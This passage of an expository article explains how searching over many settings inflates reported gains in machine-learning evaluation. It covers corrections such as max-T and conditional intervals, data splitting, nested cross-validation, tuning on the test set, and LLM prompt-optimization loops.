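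Shuffling can also check whether other corrections work. *Measured or Real?* (2026) shuffled the results of language models on four benchmarks, so that no true differences remained, and counted how often its intervals still showed one. On each benchmark, 5.0 to 7.0% of the 200 shuffles produced at least one false difference. These rates are consistent with the intended 5%, although 200 shuffles can't rule out a true rate a few points higher.

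### Testing several models on one test set

The max-T procedure also uses the largest z, but it can get the distribution from a formula instead of shuffles. Researchers estimate how strongly the results correlate, then calculate the cutoff that the largest z will stay below 95% of the time if the z values are normally distributed with those correlations. This cutoff is almost the same as Bonferroni's if the results are uncorrelated, and lower if they are positively correlated.

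Westphal and Brannath, in *Evaluation of multiple prediction models*, challenge the usual advice to evaluate only one model on the test set, because the model that scores best on scarce validation data may not be the best one. They test every model whose validation score is within one standard error of the top score, choose the final model on the test set, and use max-T to correct for the number tested.

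They simulated this with 100 candidate models and 5,000 repetitions for each scenario. A median of eight models reached the test set. Testing these instead of only the top model raised the chance of showing that the final model met a required accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, and the final model was slightly better on average. Testing all 100 candidates usually did worse than testing one, because the correction was larger. On test sets of fewer than 200 items, the family-wise error rate rose to as much as 10% instead of 5%, because the normal approximation is poor at that size.

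In *Simulation Study*, Westphal ran a larger set of simulations with up to 200 candidates and found that power rose by up to 20 points and accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. Testing about 10 to 15 models gave the best final accuracy. He also tried declaring success whenever the best measured accuracy exceeded the required accuracy. When no model was good enough, this rule still declared success up to 50% of the time.

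The method protects against unknowingly discarding a better model by testing only the one with the highest validation accuracy. In an example with fetal heart recordings, Westphal and Brannath developed models on the earlier recordings and tested eight of them on the 532 latest. The model with the highest validation accuracy, 93.5%, had the lowest test accuracy of the eight, 72.9%. The highest test accuracy was 79.5%.

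The same method works for thresholds. *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021) tested 25 versions of disease risk models, cut at different thresholds, on 190 patients. To pass, a version had to show a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 70% after the correction. The four that passed all used the lowest threshold, 0.10.

### A corrected p-value is not a corrected gain

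None of these p-values changes the figure of 2.1 points. A researcher who writes "up 3.3 points, significant after Bonferroni correction" has addressed the risk of a false positive but not the overstatement. Strict corrections can make the overstatement worse among the results that pass. If the true gain in a cell is 1 point, the standard error is 1.0, and a gain must reach 3.2 points to pass, every gain that passes is more than three times the true one.

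Westphal and Brannath also correct the estimate. They calculate the median of the largest error among all the tested models, in standard errors, and subtract that many standard errors from each model's score. For the two detectors and the correlations assumed above, the median is about 1.6, which leaves a gain of roughly 0.5 points. If the settings are not all equally good, the corrected estimate is too low more often than too high. Another way to correct the gain is to shrink it towards the average of the grid.

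*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) gives confidence intervals for the setting with the highest estimate. The conditional interval accounts for the fact that the winner's estimate must be higher than the runner-up's, so the estimate follows a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's estimate cut off. The corrected estimate is the true gain for which the observed result would be the median of that cut-off curve.

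The largest of the ten independent gains in row A of the trend example was 2.1 points, and the second largest was 0.9. The corrected estimate is 1.9, because a bell curve centred on 1.9 and cut off below 0.9 has its median at 2.1. If the runner-up had been 2.0, the estimate would be an absurd −4.7 points. In the rare cases when a very poor setting wins, it barely beats the runner-up, so a narrow win is consistent with a very poor setting, and the data contain little information about how poor it is.

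Andrews and colleagues compare this with a projection interval, which is simply wide enough to cover all the settings at once. They recommend a hybrid, which applies the conditional method but never goes outside a slightly wider projection interval. These are the 95% intervals for the peak of 2.1 points, in percentage points:

| Interval | Runner-up at 0.9 | Runner-up at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ignoring the search | 0.1 to 4.1 | 0.1 to 4.1 |
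| Projection | −0.7 to 4.9 | −0.7 to 4.9 |
| Conditional | −1.3 to 4.0 | −35 to 3.1 |
| Hybrid | −1.0 to 4.1 | −1.4 to 3.2 |

The intervals differ in what their 95% coverage means. If many teams repeated the search on fresh answers, the conditional interval would contain the true gain in 95% of the repetitions in which 0.70 won, in 95% of those in which 0.75 won, and so on. The projection and hybrid intervals would contain it in at least 95% of all repetitions, but possibly in fewer of those in which a particular setting won. A team that only cares about its own winner at 0.70 might want the conditional interval, but Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid unless there is a specific need for conditional coverage. All of these intervals are for the true gain of the setting that won, which may not be the best setting.

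Andrews and colleagues applied their method to JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States. Only the San Jose site had a large effect, where trainees earned over $6,500 more in two years. The US Department of Labor then tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect on earnings was −$1,135. In simulations based on the trial, the ordinary estimate for the best site was too high nearly 90% of the time, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

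In the real data, however, San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. The winner's curse therefore can't explain the failed replication, and the programmes or the local labour markets probably differed. The original standard errors no longer exist, so Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct them, but the true errors would have to be at least 1.72 times as large as the reconstructed ones to change the conclusion.

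The methods allow for correlated errors, but they assume the estimates are roughly normally distributed. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) found that the conditional and hybrid intervals can contain the true value too rarely when the data are not normal and samples are small. The methods also require the other settings' results, so a reader who has only the sentence about 2.1 points can't apply them.

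### What counts as a try

A grid of 40 cells is easy to count, but researchers often try other things before running it or alongside it. Chandrahas compared nine language models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions and highlighted the eight differences between neighbours in the ranking. Chandrahas had tested all 36 possible pairs, so the Holm correction covered all of them. After the correction, three of the eight differences were no longer significant, including gaps of 1.0 and 1.3 points.

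Discarded runs count as tries for the same reason. If the researchers had also tried three earlier versions of the newer detector on the same 1,000 answers, with the full grid each time, they would have searched 160 cells in total, and the Bonferroni cutoff would be a z of 3.6. The cutoff rises only from 3.2 for 40 tries to 4.1 for 1,000, so for someone who has lost track, a rough count is far better than none.

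Researchers do not need to correct for versions they dropped after looking at data other than the test set. Westphal and Brannath ask whether any of the models considered at the start is good enough, not just the few that reached the test set. They dropped the rest using separate validation data and treat them as failures, so they only need to correct for the models they tested. The two researchers with the grid had no separate data, so every version they dropped counts toward the correction.

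Tuning done in earlier papers is harder to adjust for. If fifty teams have already tuned detectors on the same 1,000 answers, a new detector may use ideas that were kept because they happened to suit those answers. No team can list all these attempts, so a correction within one paper does not cover them.

Tests that nobody ran can also count, as Gelman and Loken argue. The team that chose between recall and precision after counting each detector's flags ran only one test, so a Bonferroni correction would change nothing. Shuffling can handle this case if the team can write its rule for choosing the metric as a program. In every shuffle, the program uses the number of flags to pick the metric and then records the z, so the comparison accounts for the choice. A decision that depended on someone's judgement after seeing the results can't be rerun in this way.

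Which results belong on the list is partly a matter of judgement. A sensible rule is to include every result that the researchers could have used to support the same claim. Any of the 40 cells could have supported the claim that the newer detector is better, so all 40 belong on the list. A test of whether the newer detector runs faster addresses a different claim and can have its own correction.

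### The cost in power and the reward for hiding

Critics point out that these corrections make real gains harder to find. With the Bonferroni correction for 40 cells, the test at 0.70 would detect a true gain of 2.1 points only about 13% of the time, compared with a little more than half the time for a single planned test.

Otero and colleagues concluded that corrections generally don't reduce power, but their main simulation doesn't support so broad a claim. It measured how often a method detected every difference between several search engines when all the differences were real. Benjamini–Hochberg can't do worse than uncorrected testing by that measure, because it declares every result significant whenever all the p-values are below 0.05. On real results from 35 search systems, they instead measured the average share of real differences detected. Benjamini–Hochberg again did best among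 the corrected tests, while a shuffling test that keeps the largest difference between any two systems did worst on samples of more than 50 queries. Protecting against even one false positive therefore means missing more real differences, though a team can reduce that loss by testing fewer settings.

A more troubling objection is that corrections give teams a reason to hide the settings they tried. A team that publishes its whole grid has to report a corrected p-value far above 0.05, while a team that deletes 39 cells can report 0.037 from the same data, and readers will probably find the second paper more convincing.

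Pre-registration addresses both objections. Before they see any results, the researchers publish a dated plan that names the setting they will test. If they name accuracy at 0.70, they need no correction for the other 39 cells, which they can still report as exploration. They can instead plan to divide the 5% unevenly, for example 4% for accuracy at 0.70 and 1% for the rest of the grid. The p-value of 0.037 would then be significant, and so would a result in another cell if its z reached about 3.7.

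Researchers often add analyses after seeing their results. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) adapts the conditional method to give valid intervals for these analyses. The interval is nearly the same as an ordinary one if the researchers would almost certainly have added the analysis whatever the data showed, but it adjusts for the selection if an unusual result led them to add it.

Exploratory work rarely has a plan, so a log is more practical. Software can automatically record the date, settings and scores of every run, including those that crashed or scored poorly. If the researchers publish the log with the paper, anyone can count the tries or repeat the shuffling test. Someone could still run tests on another computer first, and a registration date proves little if the test answers were already public.

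## Choosing on some items and reporting on others

A correction estimates how much luck could have added to the best result of a search. Researchers can avoid this estimate by splitting their data, choosing a setting on one part and measuring its gain on the other. Because the second part had no influence on the choice, the measured gain is right on average, however many settings they tried. Splitting does leave less data for both choosing and measuring.

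### A single split

Suppose the researchers had randomly split their 1,000 answers into a selection set of 500 and a held-out set of 500. They would compute all 40 gains on the selection set, find that accuracy at 0.70 had the largest gain, and measure the gain for only that combination on the held-out set.

The winner's curse still inflates the winning cell's gain on the selection set. The 500 answers in the held-out set had no effect on which cell won, so the error in the cell's held-out gain averages zero.

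The table shows what different splits would give. The calculations assume, as before, that the true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and that the 40 errors are independent. All gains are in percentage points.

| Answers for choosing | Answers for measuring | Average gain of the winning cell on the selection set | Its average true gain | Standard error of the held-out gain |
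|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 750 | 4.5 | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 500 | 3.2 | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| 750 | 250 | 2.7 | 0.43 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.48 | no held-out set |

A smaller selection set leads to a slightly worse choice, and a smaller held-out set makes the reported gain less precise. With an even split, a held-out gain of 2.1 points would have a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.9.

Splitting can need less data than a correction. To detect a true gain of 2.1 points with 80% power, the researchers need about 1,800 held-out answers, or 3,600 in all if they use as many for choosing. The Bonferroni correction for 40 cells needs about 3,800. With only four cells, the correction would need about 2,500, so it is the better choice for a short list of settings. With a split, the researchers also don't have to count what they tried, and they get an unbiased estimate of the gain as well as a valid p-value.

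The guarantee holds only if the two sets are separate. Questions from the same document, or scans from the same patient, should all go into the same set. The researchers also have to use the held-out set only once, as in the holdout method.

A held-out set doesn't remove luck in training either. Suppose a team trains the newer detector with five seeds and keeps the run that scores best on the selection set. That run may really be a better program, and its held-out accuracy will be right for it. But anyone who trains the detector again will probably get an ordinary run. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best of five runs is up to 0.9 points better than the average one, so the team would overstate the method's accuracy by that much.

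### Cross-validation, and why it needs a second layer

Many medical datasets have so few patients that setting half aside would not leave enough to train on. Cross-validation uses every patient for both training and testing. Researchers divide the data into, for example, five parts called folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. The average of the five scores is a nearly unbiased estimate of how well one setting chosen in advance performs. If the researchers do this for many settings and report the best average, that average is subject to the winner's curse, because every patient influenced the choice.

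In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009), Boulesteix and Strobl measured how large the effect can be. They used data on the activity of thousands of genes in samples from colon and prostate cancer studies. From ten standard methods, such as random forests and support vector machines, they built 124 variants that differed in how many genes they used, how they picked those genes and how they were tuned. They then randomly reassigned the labels "cancer" and "healthy" 20 times, which removed any real connection with the genes, and ran all 124 variants with cross-validation each time.

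The lowest of the 124 error rates had a median of 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data. The colon set has 40 tumour samples and 22 normal ones, so a program that always answers "tumour" is wrong 35% of the time. In the prostate set, which has 52 tumour samples and 50 normal ones, the same program is wrong 49% of the time. Reporting only the best variant therefore created an apparent advantage of roughly four and eight points over always answering "tumour", even though the data contained no real signal. Boulesteix and Strobl had cross-validated each variant correctly, including choosing the genes afresh in every round, so the bias came entirely from picking the best variant afterwards.

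*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows that a long search can also make the chosen setting worse. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 items each from a known formula, so they could calculate any classifier's true error. On each dataset, an optimiser adjusted the classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validated error. On average, the cross-validated error kept falling throughout the search, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the optimiser had started to fit chance patterns in the 64 items.

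Cawley and Talbot argue that the choice of settings is a part of training, so researchers should repeat it every time they train on a new sample. Nested cross-validation does this with two layers:

1. The researchers divide the data into five folds and set one aside.
2. On the other four, they run ordinary cross-validation for every setting and choose the best.
3. They train on all four folds with that setting and score the result once on the fold they set aside.
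4. They repeat this for each fold and average the five scores.

Nested cross-validation computes each score on items that weren't used to choose the setting being scored. Its main drawback is the extra computing. With 40 settings that each need their own training run, and five folds in each layer, it takes 1,005 runs instead of 200. Nesting the choice of a threshold takes far less computing, because changing the threshold doesn't require retraining.

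The researchers with the two detectors could fix accuracy as the metric and choose only the threshold. (If they chose the metric too, different folds might use different metrics, and the average would mix accuracy with recall.) They would choose the threshold with the largest gain on 800 answers, measure its gain on the other 200, and do this five times so that each answer is held out once. The reported gain would then use all 1,000 answers, and its standard error would be about 1.0 point instead of the 1.4 for an even split. This standard error is approximate because each answer also helps choose the threshold for the other four folds, so the five results are not fully independent.

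The folds may also choose different thresholds. If they choose 0.70, 0.55, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, the average result describes the procedure of taking whichever threshold looks best on 800 answers, not the detector at 0.70. Such disagreement suggests that the differences in performance between thresholds are mostly noise.

### Repeated splits and eleven language models

The result of one random split depends partly on which items land in which half. Researchers can reduce this dependence by splitting the same data many times, choosing a threshold on one half and measuring it on the other each time, and averaging the held-out results. Each additional split soon adds little precision because it reuses the same items. In simulations with 500 questions and ten candidates, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* found that going from one split to five narrowed the confidence interval by 22%, and going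 from five to ten narrowed it by only another 4%.

The same paper tested four ways of reporting results, using real language models. The researchers examined whether a tuned prompt (the instructions placed before each question) beat the default one on eleven open models. They tuned prompts for the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro by random search and with DSPy, a software library that writes and tests prompts automatically. Each search had one of four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The search used 100 questions and produced a shortlist of ten prompts for random search or six for DSPy. The researchers then scored the shortlist on separate questions, 1,251 for maths or 1,101 for law.

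Simply reporting the top prompt means quoting the highest score on all these questions. The researchers compared this with a single split, ten repeated splits, and their new method, SIREN. SIREN also uses ten splits, but instead of picking one prompt in each split, it gives every prompt on the shortlist a weight, with larger weights for prompts that score higher on the selection half. The researchers judged all four methods against a reference value for each tuned system. The table shows how far the top prompt's score was above the reference on average, and how often each method gave the right sign of the gain over the default prompt. Each row covers 44 cases (eleven models at four budgets).

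| Subject and tuning method | Overstatement by the top prompt (points) | Right sign: top prompt | Right sign: single split | Right sign: repeated splits | Right sign: SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | 3.1 | 21 | 35 | 29 | 42 |
| Maths, DSPy | 1.4 | 33 | 31 | 39 | 43 |
| Law, random search | 1.9 | 15 | 20 | 27 | 42 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.0 | 40 | 35 | 40 | 40 |

On the maths questions with random search, reporting the top prompt gave the right sign in fewer than half of the cases, while SIREN gave it in nearly all. But the researchers point out that the reference value follows SIREN's own weighting rule, which weights the prompts almost equally. The weight is proportional to the exponential of the score, and scores lie between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 40% accuracy gets only 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the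 whole shortlist, which is what a user would get by drawing one of the ten prompts almost at random, and few people would use a system that way.

For example, with Phi-3.5 on maths, using random search and the smallest budget, the default prompt scored 19.2% and the top tuned prompt 23.4%. A single split gave 23.3% on held-out questions and repeated splits gave 23.5%, so the top prompt's lead was not luck. The reference was 17.5%, below the default, because most of the other prompts were poor. The table therefore counts all three results above 23% as having the wrong sign, although someone who used the best prompt would have gained about four points.

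When the researchers compared each method with fresh data for the rule it follows, reporting the top prompt did as well as SIREN. The average errors were 0.22 and 0.24 points, and both gave the right sign in 165 of the 176 cases. So most of the 1.0 to 3.1 points in the table must be the difference between a top prompt and an average prompt. The gap between the top prompt and ordinary repeated splits, which also pick a single prompt, is a better guide to the winner's curse here. That gap was 0.7 to 0.9 points in each of the four rows, which is probably a little too high because choosing on half the questions finds slightly worse prompts.

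The paper's simulation avoids this difficulty. All candidates had the same true accuracy of about 60%, so averaging them and picking one come to the same thing. The researchers scored the candidates on 500 questions and repeated this 2,000 times for each number of candidates:

| Candidates tried | Average bias of the best score (points) | Average bias of SIREN (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
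| 5 | +2.3 | 0.0 |
| 10 | +3.1 | +0.1 |
| 20 | +3.7 | +0.1 |
| 50 | +4.0 | −0.3 |

These values are close to what the factor for K predicts. If the errors were independent, the standard error of 2.2 points would give 1.9 points for three candidates and 4.9 for 50. But the candidates all answered the same questions, some of which were harder than others, so their errors had a correlation of roughly 0.2. Allowing for this correlation lowers the predictions to 1.6 and 4.3 points.

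When two candidates are nearly tied, the winner changes from split to split, and the usual formulas for repeated splits ignore this extra variation. SIREN was designed to fix this. In another simulation with two candidates, intervals based on picking a winner in each split contained the true value only 89.8% of the time at worst, instead of 95%. Intervals based on weights contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time. A team that wants to use a single prompt can still use repeated splits, but should treat the interval as somewhat too narrow.

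### Choosing a threshold on the wrong kind of data

Choosing the threshold on a separate set of items prevents the winner's curse even if those items are of a different kind from the held-out ones. But the threshold may then work poorly on the held-out items, because a score that is high for one kind of item can be ordinary for another.

Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, studied programs that try to detect whether a particular text was in a language model's training data. They applied six such methods to texts about programming, half of which the model had trained on, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers calibrated each method's cut-off on other programming texts, on texts of three other kinds, or without any labelled examples:

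| Data used to set the cut-off | Average accuracy of the six methods |
|---|---|
| Programming texts | 70.2% |
| Instructions for the model to follow | 68.7% |
| General questions and answers | 67.2% |
| Mathematics | 58.7% |
| No labels (three techniques) | 60.4% to 66.4% |

Matching data gave the best average, and mismatched data scored 1.5 to 11.5 points lower. Single methods varied even more. One uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Its accuracy was about the same with a cut-off chosen on programming texts (70.4%) as with one chosen on general questions (70.9%), but it fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing, with one chosen on mathematics.

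Perplexity depends heavily on the subject of a text. Zhang and colleagues found that it separated question-and-answer texts from mathematics texts with an AUROC of 0.949 when the model had trained on neither. A cut-off that separates familiar from unfamiliar mathematics can therefore classify nearly all texts on another subject the same way.

A threshold chosen on one subject may not suit either detector on another. If the researchers chose 0.70 on history questions and measured the gain on medical ones, the held-out gain would be an unbiased estimate for medical questions at 0.70. But it might be much smaller than the gain either detector could achieve with a threshold suited to medicine, and the comparison could favour whichever detector's scores shift less between subjects. A few hundred labelled medical answers would help more in choosing the threshold than thousands of labelled history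 answers.

### When tuning on the test set does little harm

Textbooks forbid choosing settings on the test set, but researchers often do it, sometimes because they have little alternative. The organisers of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, keep the test labels secret, so teams commonly tune and report results on the same public development set. The developers of BERT, an influential language model, used this set to choose the best settings and, for the smaller tasks, the best of several random restarts.

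Fregonara (2026) tested how much harm tuning on the test set does in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. The thesis used two benchmarks, MNIST-1D (handwritten digits turned into one-dimensional signals) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Tuning on the test set inflated the results only slightly and left the ranking of the models unchanged. A paper with the same title by Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) added three GLUE tasks, for a total of 36,000 trained models.

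For each of eight models per benchmark, they randomly split the data into training, validation and test sets and trained the model with 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the size of the training steps. They then compared the test accuracy of the combination that did best on the test set with that of the combination that did best on the validation set. They repeated the whole process 30 times. The validation and test sets were the same size and came from the same pool, so the combinations chosen on each were equally good on average. The difference in test accuracy therefore directly measures the winner's curse.

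| Benchmark | Test items | Average overstatement (points) | Range over eight models | Models that overtake a rival if only they tune on the test set | Models that overtake a rival if all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 509 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 5 | 1 |
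| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4 | 1 |

On all five benchmarks, the best model stayed the best when all eight models were tuned on the test set. The only changes in ranking were two swaps between neighbouring models whose scores differed by 0.3 points or less. The harm was much greater when only one model was tuned on the test set. On RTE, BERT scored 67.9% after tuning on the validation set, 0.7 points behind another model, XLNet. After tuning on the test set, BERT scored 69.6%, and it would have appeared to lead by 1.1 points if XLNet had still been tuned on the validation set.

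These results also show that whether tuning on the test set is fairly safe depends mostly on the size of the set. On CIFAR-10, with about 11,000 test images, the overstatement was about a tenth of a point, but on the four smaller test sets it averaged 0.6 to 1.8 points, as large as many published gains.

As in any best-of-K choice, the gain is overstated less when the candidates are few or similar, or when the real differences between them are large. On CIFAR-10, the same combination scored best on both the validation set and the test set in nearly half of the runs, so those runs had no overstatement. On MRPC this happened in only about one run in eight.

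The third condition is equal tuning, which cancels most of the overstatement in the difference between two scores, as it does for two Best-F1 scores. Some remains because models can gain different amounts from the same tuning. On RTE, the weakest model gained 2.8 points from tuning on the test set and the strongest only 1.3. Tuning on the test set instead of the validation set narrowed the gap between the two best models from 0.54 points to 0.23 without changing the ranking, so a stable ranking does not guarantee that a reported gain is accurate.

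Fregonara and colleagues call the effect small partly because it was less than the normal variation between runs for 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. That comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because averaging over more runs reduces the variation but not the overstatement. On RTE, the standard deviation between runs was about 2.3 points. Averaging 30 runs reduces it to 0.4, but the overstatement stays at 1.8.

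They also tested the CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images collected in the same way. Models tuned on the original test set scored 86.12% on these images and models tuned on the validation set scored 86.16%, so the small advantage on the original test images did not carry over to new ones.

The experiments tried only 30 random combinations per run, so a longer search, or one that uses earlier results to choose what to try next, could do more damage. Fregonara and colleagues don't recommend tuning on the test set, but they suggest that researchers who do it say so and that their results be compared only with others tuned the same way. They cite a 2026 audit of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body, in which one model that the auditors deliberately tuned on the test set rose into the top ranks.

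## Search loops that keep whatever scores better

The researchers with the two detectors ran one sweep and picked the best cell. Many teams now leave the search to a program, often a language model, that proposes a change, scores it on a small fixed set of items, keeps it if the score rises, and repeats, sometimes hundreds of times. The winner of each round becomes the baseline for the next, so its lucky error stays in the score that later candidates have to beat, even though each round looks like a single fair comparison.

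### How luck carries over

Suppose such a program tries 40 changes to the newer detector, one after another, and scores every version on the same 1,000 answers at a threshold of 0.70. None of the changes affects the true accuracy. The errors in the versions' scores are independent, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference between two versions' scores has the usual standard error of 1.0 points.

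The program always keeps the version with the luckiest score so far. After 40 changes, that score is the best of 41 and is on average 1.5 points above the version's true score. The chance that a change is kept falls from 50% for the first to 1 in 41 for the fortieth, so the program keeps only about three in all. Its log would show three improvements that add up to 1.5 points, even though the whole gain is noise.

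The inflated score also makes real improvements harder to find. A change that truly adds 1.0 point has an 84% chance of beating the original version, but only about a 25% chance of beating the winner of 40 earlier rounds. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It is weaker when a change alters few answers, because the new version keeps most of the old one's luck, but that luck can then build up from round to round.

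### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the overstatement in loops where Qwen models improve their own instructions. The model starts from one sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, it is given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a fixed selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang measure the real accuracy on another 600 items that the loop never uses.

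Their main study was pre-registered and used eight seeds for each setting. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The overstatement is the final selection score minus the held-out accuracy. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model size and task | Real gain, 16 selection items | Overstatement, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Overstatement, 256 items |
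|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 items, one more correct answer raises the score by 6.25 points. On Banking77, selection scores rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell slightly. The larger set led to better instructions on TREC, but not clearly on the other tasks.

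Luck built up in the current instruction's score over the generations. With 16 items, the score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 points in the last ten, after subtracting the starting instruction's error. With 256 items, the averages were 0.0 and 1.7 points.

Most proposals made things worse. In separate runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction. In some of these runs, the share of rewrites with a higher selection score fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in the last ten, while the share that did better on the held-out items fell only to 16%. Most of these late gains were too small for the held-out set to measure reliably, so the loops may not have missed much, even though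 the gap looks like lock-in.

Drawing a new selection set in every round would remove the inherited luck, but it would let harmful changes accumulate when most proposals are harmful. Suppose every change to the newer detector lowers its accuracy by 1.0 point, and the program compares the versions on 1,000 fresh answers each time. A change would still score better than the current version 16% of the time. Over 40 rounds, the program would keep about six changes and lose about six points, while recording a gain for each change it kept.

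Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items. The loop with fresh sets kept 33 changes over three seeds instead of 16, and its real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three seeds in one setting are weak evidence, and the fresh-set runs also had fewer valid candidates to choose from. Still, the result fits the idea that an inflated baseline keeps a loop from accepting some bad changes.

### Starting from a good instruction

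A one-sentence instruction leaves a lot of room for improvement, so part of the measured gain is real. The overstatement matters more when little improvement is left. Hu and Tang therefore restarted their loop from a competent instruction, now using the newer Qwen3.5-4B. They did the same with GEPA, starting it from its own best earlier program. GEPA rewrites a prompt by analysing its failures and returns the version with the best validation score.

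| Search and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

On 16 items, a gain of 25 points is four more correct answers. The table shows that the validation scores GEPA uses to choose a program are a poor guide to how much the program improved. It does not cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which use separate test sets.

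The larger validation set did not make GEPA's programs reliably better. Hu and Tang gave both versions the same number of evaluations. On TREC, that was enough to test 114 candidate programs with 16 validation items but only 11 with 256. Testing more candidates made up for the noisier scores used to choose among them. In MIPROv2, an optimizer that picks from a fixed list of proposed instructions, the larger set raised the real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points but used sixteen times as many evaluations.

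### Stricter rules for keeping a change

If the simple rule keeps too many lucky changes, a stricter one might help. Hu and Tang compared it with three alternatives in the pre-registered study:

- A significance test keeps the best candidate only if it beats the current instruction in a one-sided McNemar test at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half.
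- A Bayesian gate uses a pilot experiment to estimate how good proposals usually are, shrinks each measured gain accordingly, and keeps a change only if the expected true gain is positive.

With 16 items, none of the alternatives reliably beat the simple rule over whole runs. The Bayesian gate finished 2.1 points behind it on average (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1), and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind. On TREC, the significance test lost 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

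The small sets explain much of this. To pass the significance test, a candidate has to get at least five more items right than the current instruction, a gain of 31 points on 16 items. Over eight runs on TREC, two changes passed the test for the smaller model and one for the larger. Select-then-confirm has only eight items for choosing a candidate and eight for confirming it. The gate depends on its pilot, and on GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run, the gate finished 5.7 points behind the simple rule.

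The gate helped on isolated decisions. When Hu and Tang drew 16 fresh items for each decision, the simple rule lowered real accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the gate did 0.77 points better. That advantage disappeared in complete runs on a reused set. Lock-in is a plausible reason, because an inflated baseline already makes the simple rule stricter, but the experiments do not isolate its effect.

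*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports a much better result for a strict rule. The rule compares the old and new versions on the same items and treats the comparison as a betting game. The stake starts at 1 and doesn't change on items where the versions agree. It is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new version is right and by 0.5 when only the old one is. PACE keeps the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight increases. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the test stops.

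ZayxShawn ran small Qwen models repeatedly on the same 40 problems and checked every kept change on 120 others. When no real improvement was available, the simple rule of accepting whatever scored better kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them brought no gain on the 120 other problems. PACE kept fewer than one per run. In another test, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the program could remove for a large gain, and PACE removed it and made no other change.

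ZayxShawn's loops had either one large improvement available or none, so a strict rule lost little. The Qwen2.5 loops on TREC instead collected several gains one after another, and a strict rule missed many of them. When ZayxShawn reduced the planted gain to 18 points, PACE captured only 14 points, while the simple rule captured all 18.

PACE's 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, not to a whole run. Hu and Tang add that the limit no longer holds if the search picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses the items across rounds.

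### Auditing the result instead of the search

Hu and Tang got a clearer benefit by leaving the search alone and correcting only the reported gain. They took 64 items that played no part in selection and scored two instructions on them, the original and the one the loop held after 19 generations. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that the loop itself uses with 16 selection items. Over 151 runs, they compared several ways of estimating the gain with the gain on 300 other held-out items:

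| Source of the estimate | Extra evaluations | Average bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own selection scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection scores after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 32 audit items | 64 | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| 64 audit items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
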